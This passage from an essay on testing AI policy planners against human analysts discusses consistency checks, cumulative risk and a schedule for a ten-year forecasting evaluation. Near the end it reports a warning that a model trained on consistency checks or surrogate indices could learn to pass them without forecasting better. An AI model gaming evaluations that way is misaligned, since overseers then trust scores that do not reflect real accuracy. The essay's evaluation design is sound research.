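Coherent forecasts can also be badly wrong about cumulative risk. Suppose one planner estimates that a policy has a 1 per cent chance of causing a financial crisis each year, and another estimates 10 per cent. If the years are independent, the chances of at least one crisis over ten years are 9.6 and 65 per cent. Both planners can do this calculation correctly, so no consistency check can show which yearly estimate is right.

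Comparing AI planners with human analysts on consistency would also favor the planners, which can correct contradictions among thousands of answers before submitting them. People can show foresight even when their answers contradict each other, as Tetlock's proliferation experts did. Consistency therefore works best as a screening test that each side can retake.

The models in this study are old, and its questions resolved within months. Better evidence may come in 2028, because Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions that resolve by the end of that year and turned them into 3,000 consistency checks. If researchers kept enough models' answers from 2024, they can then see whether the most consistent models were also the most accurate over four years.

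### A schedule for a ten-year test

None of these early scores can replace the final outcomes, but a government could use them for decisions that it can reverse later. Suppose an examiner collects forecasts from AI planners and human analysts for a new group of policies every year, at horizons of one, three, five and ten years. The schedule for each group could look like this:

| Time after the forecasts | New evidence | Decisions it could support |
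|---|---|---|
| First week | Contradictions, and disagreements between planners and analysts | Which forecasts to send back, and which side effects to monitor |
| One year | First outcomes, with trend lines as a baseline | Whether to use a planner for one-year forecasts |
| Three years | Three-year outcomes, and surrogate indices where earlier studies support them | Whether to extend, change or end a pilot program |
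| Five years | Five-year outcomes, and short-run scores for newer models | Whether to keep the forecasting procedure, and how much weight to give planners on similar policies |
| Ten years | Ten-year outcomes | How far to trust longer forecasts in the archive, and which early scores to rely on in future |

As in the driving-charge test, an outside body should keep both sides' forecasts sealed. It should also archive the planner's exact version and settings, and everything either side read, in case someone later disputes a result.

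The government should keep its analysts forecasting even if the planner does well in the first year. Without new human forecasts, nobody could tell whether later planners were better than people or had merely been given policies that were easier to forecast. A good one-year score would also be a weak reason to let a planner decide anything hard to undo, such as closing a railway.

Developers should not train planners on the early scores. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to pass the checks without forecasting better, and a model trained on a surrogate index could learn to ignore whatever the index omits.

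By 2036, the first group of policies would have both early scores and ten-year outcomes. The examiner could then check whether the planners that led after one or three years still led after ten, which the 2022 tournament cannot yet show. If they did, a government could judge the models of 2036 by their early scores with much more confidence, even though the evidence came from models retired years before. If the early leaders fell behind, the government could give those scores less weight, and researchers could rerun the preserved models to see which effects they had missed.
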